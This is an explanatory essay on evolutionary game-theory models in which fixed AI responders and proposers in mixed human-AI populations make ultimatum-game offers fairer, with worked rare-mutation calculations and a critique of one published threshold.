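Suppose 40 of 100 human responders are strict. A low offer then earns 0.9 × 60/100 = 0.54 on average, and proposers tend to switch to it. Adding ten strict AI responders lowers this to 0.9 × 60/110 = 0.49, which is less than a fair offer earns. But if all 100 people are lenient, it takes more than 80 AI responders to make low offers earn less than fair ones. A smaller number can still have an effect, because people may copy them.

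### Calculating the long run

In models of imitation, random changes of strategy, called mutations, serve as errors. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a simple way to calculate long-run behavior when mutations are rare. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) extends it to games with a separate population for each role.

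If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either dies out or takes over its role before the next one appears. Nearly all the time, then, all the people in a role do the same thing. That leaves four states, since offers can be low or fair and responders can be lenient or strict. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start from one of the four states and let one person change strategy.
2. Find the chance that the new strategy takes over that person's role.
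3. Do this for every possible change, then find the share of time in each state at which moves in and moves out balance.

The second step is easy because the other role doesn't change while the new strategy spreads, so its advantage *g* stays the same. Among *N* people with no AI agents in their role, the chance of a takeover is

(1 − e^(−β*g*)) / (1 − e^(−*N*β*g*)),

or 1/*N* if *g* is zero. When responders are lenient, a fair proposer earns 0.4 less than the others, so at β = 0.1 fair offers take over with a chance of 0.08%. The chance of the reverse change is 4%.

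An AI agent changes these chances because people can always copy it. When all offers are fair, one strict person among 100 lenient ones has a 1% chance of starting a takeover. With one AI responder, the chance rises to 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or 19%. The table gives the chance of each change at β = 0.1, followed by the chance of its reverse.

| Change | No AI agents | One AI responder |
|---|---|---|
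| Low to fair offers, lenient responders | 0.08% / 4.0% | 0.08% / 3.9% |
| Low to fair offers, strict responders | 4.9% / 0.03% | 4.9% / 0.03% |
| Lenient to strict responders, low offers | 0.6% / 1.6% | 15.5% / 0.4% |
| Lenient to strict responders, fair offers | 1% / 1% | 19% / 0.2% |

Balancing the moves gives these long-run shares of time, again at β = 0.1.

| AI agents | Low offers, lenient | Fair offers, lenient | Low offers, strict | Fair offers, strict |
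|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 7% | 5% | 32% |
| One proposer | 17% | 37% | under 1% | 46% |
| One responder | under 1% | 1% | 1% | 98% |

A single AI responder has far more effect than a single AI proposer. An AI proposer encourages people to make fair offers, but strict and lenient responders both accept those offers, so nobody has a reason to be strict. Leniency can still spread by chance, and low offers then return. An AI responder gives people a strict responder to copy and makes low offers less profitable.

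### How this differs from stochastic stability

Both methods let errors become rare. Under adaptive play, a population usually needs many errors to leave a convention, but here a single mutant can end any state. The population therefore spends a positive share of its time in each of the four states even as errors become rare. This makes all four stochastically stable by the formal definition, so the useful prediction is the size of each share.

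The relative frequency of different mutations matters too, as in Chassang's model of sharing farms. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, ten agents choose among three strategies, and the population spends 6% of its time at the second. If agents who use that strategy become 100 times less likely to mutate, that figure rises to 87%.

The method doesn't cover adaptive play, because it assumes that agents adopt unused strategies only by mutation, and in adaptive play a best reply may be a strategy nobody has tried. It also doesn't always select one convention when interests conflict. Veller and Hayward study two populations that choose between conventions worth (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the populations have the same size and selection intensity, they spend equal time at each convention.

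### How many AI agents it takes

Higher selection intensity makes people less willing to copy a strategy that earns less, so changing their behaviour takes more AI agents. The table, based on the calculation above, shows how many AI responders, with no AI proposers, are needed for full fairness (fair offers and strict responders) to prevail more than half the time.

| Selection intensity β | AI responders needed |
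|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 76 |

In the model's published results, a few AI agents are also enough when β is 1 or less, but the threshold for β = 100 is 58 responders instead of 76. In those results, AI proposers alone have no effect at that β, but they can replace some of the responders, so 20 responders and 38 proposers also suffice.

The published threshold of 58 AI responders is doubtful. With 58 AI responders and 100 lenient people, a low offer earns 0.57, more than the 0.5 a fair offer earns. The chance that fair offers take over is then about 10⁻²⁹⁹, while the chance that leniency takes over in the fully fair state is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the population should spend nearly all its time at low offers. With 57 AI responders, the chance that fair offers take over would be about 10⁻³¹⁵. That is below the normal range of standard computer arithmetic, so the threshold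 may reflect a limit of the computation.

The model also includes a discriminating AI proposer, which offers 0.5 to strict responders and 0.1 to lenient ones. This gives people a reason to be strict, which unconditional generosity doesn't. In the published results, about eight such agents are enough at β = 100. The calculation above gives 13, still far fewer than 76. But these agents need to know each responder's strategy, and the model assumes they always do. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* warns that well-informed agents can have unexpected effects, because people also learn from one another and may settle into equilibria that nobody intended.

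To test whether the results held more generally, the researchers varied the low and fair offers, the selection intensity, and the numbers of unconditional AI proposers and responders. The population spent nearly all its time in full fairness in about 88% of the scenarios, while low offers with lenient responders dominated in about 10%. Fairness did best when the low offer was very low and the fair offer wasn't too generous. With discriminating proposers and no AI responders, the population spent nearly all its time in full fairness in about half of the scenarios.

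The 88% depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. The number of AI responders ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, so only one scenario in 21 had none. Half of the scenarios also had a selection intensity of 1 or less, where five AI responders are usually enough. The averages are better for comparing the two roles. As the number of AI responders rose from 0 to 100, the average share of time at full fairness rose from about 30% to nearly 100%. The same increase in AI proposers raised it only from about 85% to 95%.

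These figures don't measure how long an unfair population takes to change. At β = 0.1, adding one AI responder reduces the number of strict mutants that must appear before the population changes from about 170 to about six. At β = 10, 19 AI responders make full fairness the most common state in the long run, but more than 10²¹ strict mutants would still have to appear before a population that starts with low offers and lenient responders changed, so its starting point would determine the outcome for any realistic length of time.

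### A strategy that can't die out

The AI agents also violate Fudenberg and Imhof's assumption that a strategy nobody uses stays absent until a mutation brings it back, because lenient people can copy a strict AI responder at any time. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, shows that a population of imitators can leave any state without mutations if each strategy has at least one agent committed to it.

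In the hybrid model, only the fair strategies have committed agents. People can therefore become strict without a mutation, but once they are all strict, only a mutation can bring leniency back. If mutations are rare enough, a single AI responder keeps people at full fairness at least 99% of the time, at every selection intensity in the table.

For the rare-mutation method to be accurate, however, mutations may have to be extremely rare. At β = 100, the chance that strictness spreads from one copy of a single AI responder to all 100 people is about 10⁻⁴²⁸. At more ordinary mutation rates, the correction is small. With one mutation per thousand imitation attempts, the number of AI responders needed at β = 10 falls from 19 to about 17. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) studies more generally when the method is accurate.

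The way agents imitate can also change the long-run prediction, as the kind of error does in the contract game. Sandholm compares agents that are more likely to switch when their own payoff is low with agents that are more likely to switch when the other player's payoff is high. Large populations of either kind behave almost identically over limited periods, but in certain simple coordination games, the first kind ends up in the long run at the convention with the highest payoff for everyone, and the second at the safer one.

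### An earlier model with groups

The idea of adding fixed agents to make an ultimatum game fairer goes back at least to *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019). In its model, one member of a group of ten makes an offer to the other nine, who share it equally if enough of them accept. Pro-social agents offer 0.6 and vote against anything lower. Asocial agents offer 0.1 and accept 0.1, while generous agents offer 0.6 but accept 0.1. Every agent can take either role, so a fixed pro-social agent acts as both a fair proposer and a strict responder.

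When five acceptances were enough, making ten of the 100 agents permanently pro-social raised the long-run share of pro-social agents to more than 80%. Santos and colleagues say this happened because the other agents had more pro-social agents to copy and asocial agents had more of their offers refused.

At first, pro-social behavior must spread mostly through copying. If everyone else is asocial, a low offer fails only when at least five of the ten fixed agents are among the nine responders, about once in 2,700 offers. Selection is also very weak in this model. Asocial agents earn only about 0.05 more than pro-social ones in such a population, so an asocial agent that looks at a pro-social one still copies it about 49% of the time. The result is therefore closest to the low-intensity cases in the 2026 model, where a few AI agents are enough.

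Santos and colleagues also ran an experiment with 400 people to test how the voting rule affects offers. In groups of ten, the average offer was 27% when only one of the nine responders had to accept and 35% when all nine did. The experiment included no artificial agents, but they suggest adding robots or virtual agents with fixed behaviour as a next step. In later theoretical work, Pires and Santos (2025) find that limited contact with a fixed-strategy agent can change people's reputations and encourage cooperation.

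### Who pays for the refusals

Each time an AI responder refuses a low offer, its owner loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9. Once all offers are fair, this cost disappears, but lenient responders then earn the same 0.5 as strict ones. Each owner would therefore do best if other people's agents did the refusing. The 2026 paper acknowledges that maintaining agents that refuse low offers costs money and could lower overall welfare even as it increases fairness. It leaves weighing these costs against the gain in fairness to future work.

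The AI agents also never learn, which makes them effective. If they copied higher earners as people do, strict AI responders would tend to become lenient while offers were low. Some Q-learners learned to refuse low offers, but they met the same partner repeatedly and could benefit from that partner's later offers. Here, any improvement in offers benefits all responders, including those who never refused anything. The researchers propose testing agents that use reinforcement learning or language models, which could adjust their offers and thresholds to the people around them.

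Both hybrid models are theoretical and include no data on how people respond to fixed AI agents. People might copy an AI agent less readily than another person. In the 2026 model, if people never copied AI agents, adding one AI responder at β = 0.1 would leave full fairness at about 32% of the time instead of raising it to 98%. An experiment could test whether people copy AI agents less readily by telling some proposers and responders that the fixed players are AI agents, telling others that they are people, and comparing how often each group adopts the fixed players' strategy.
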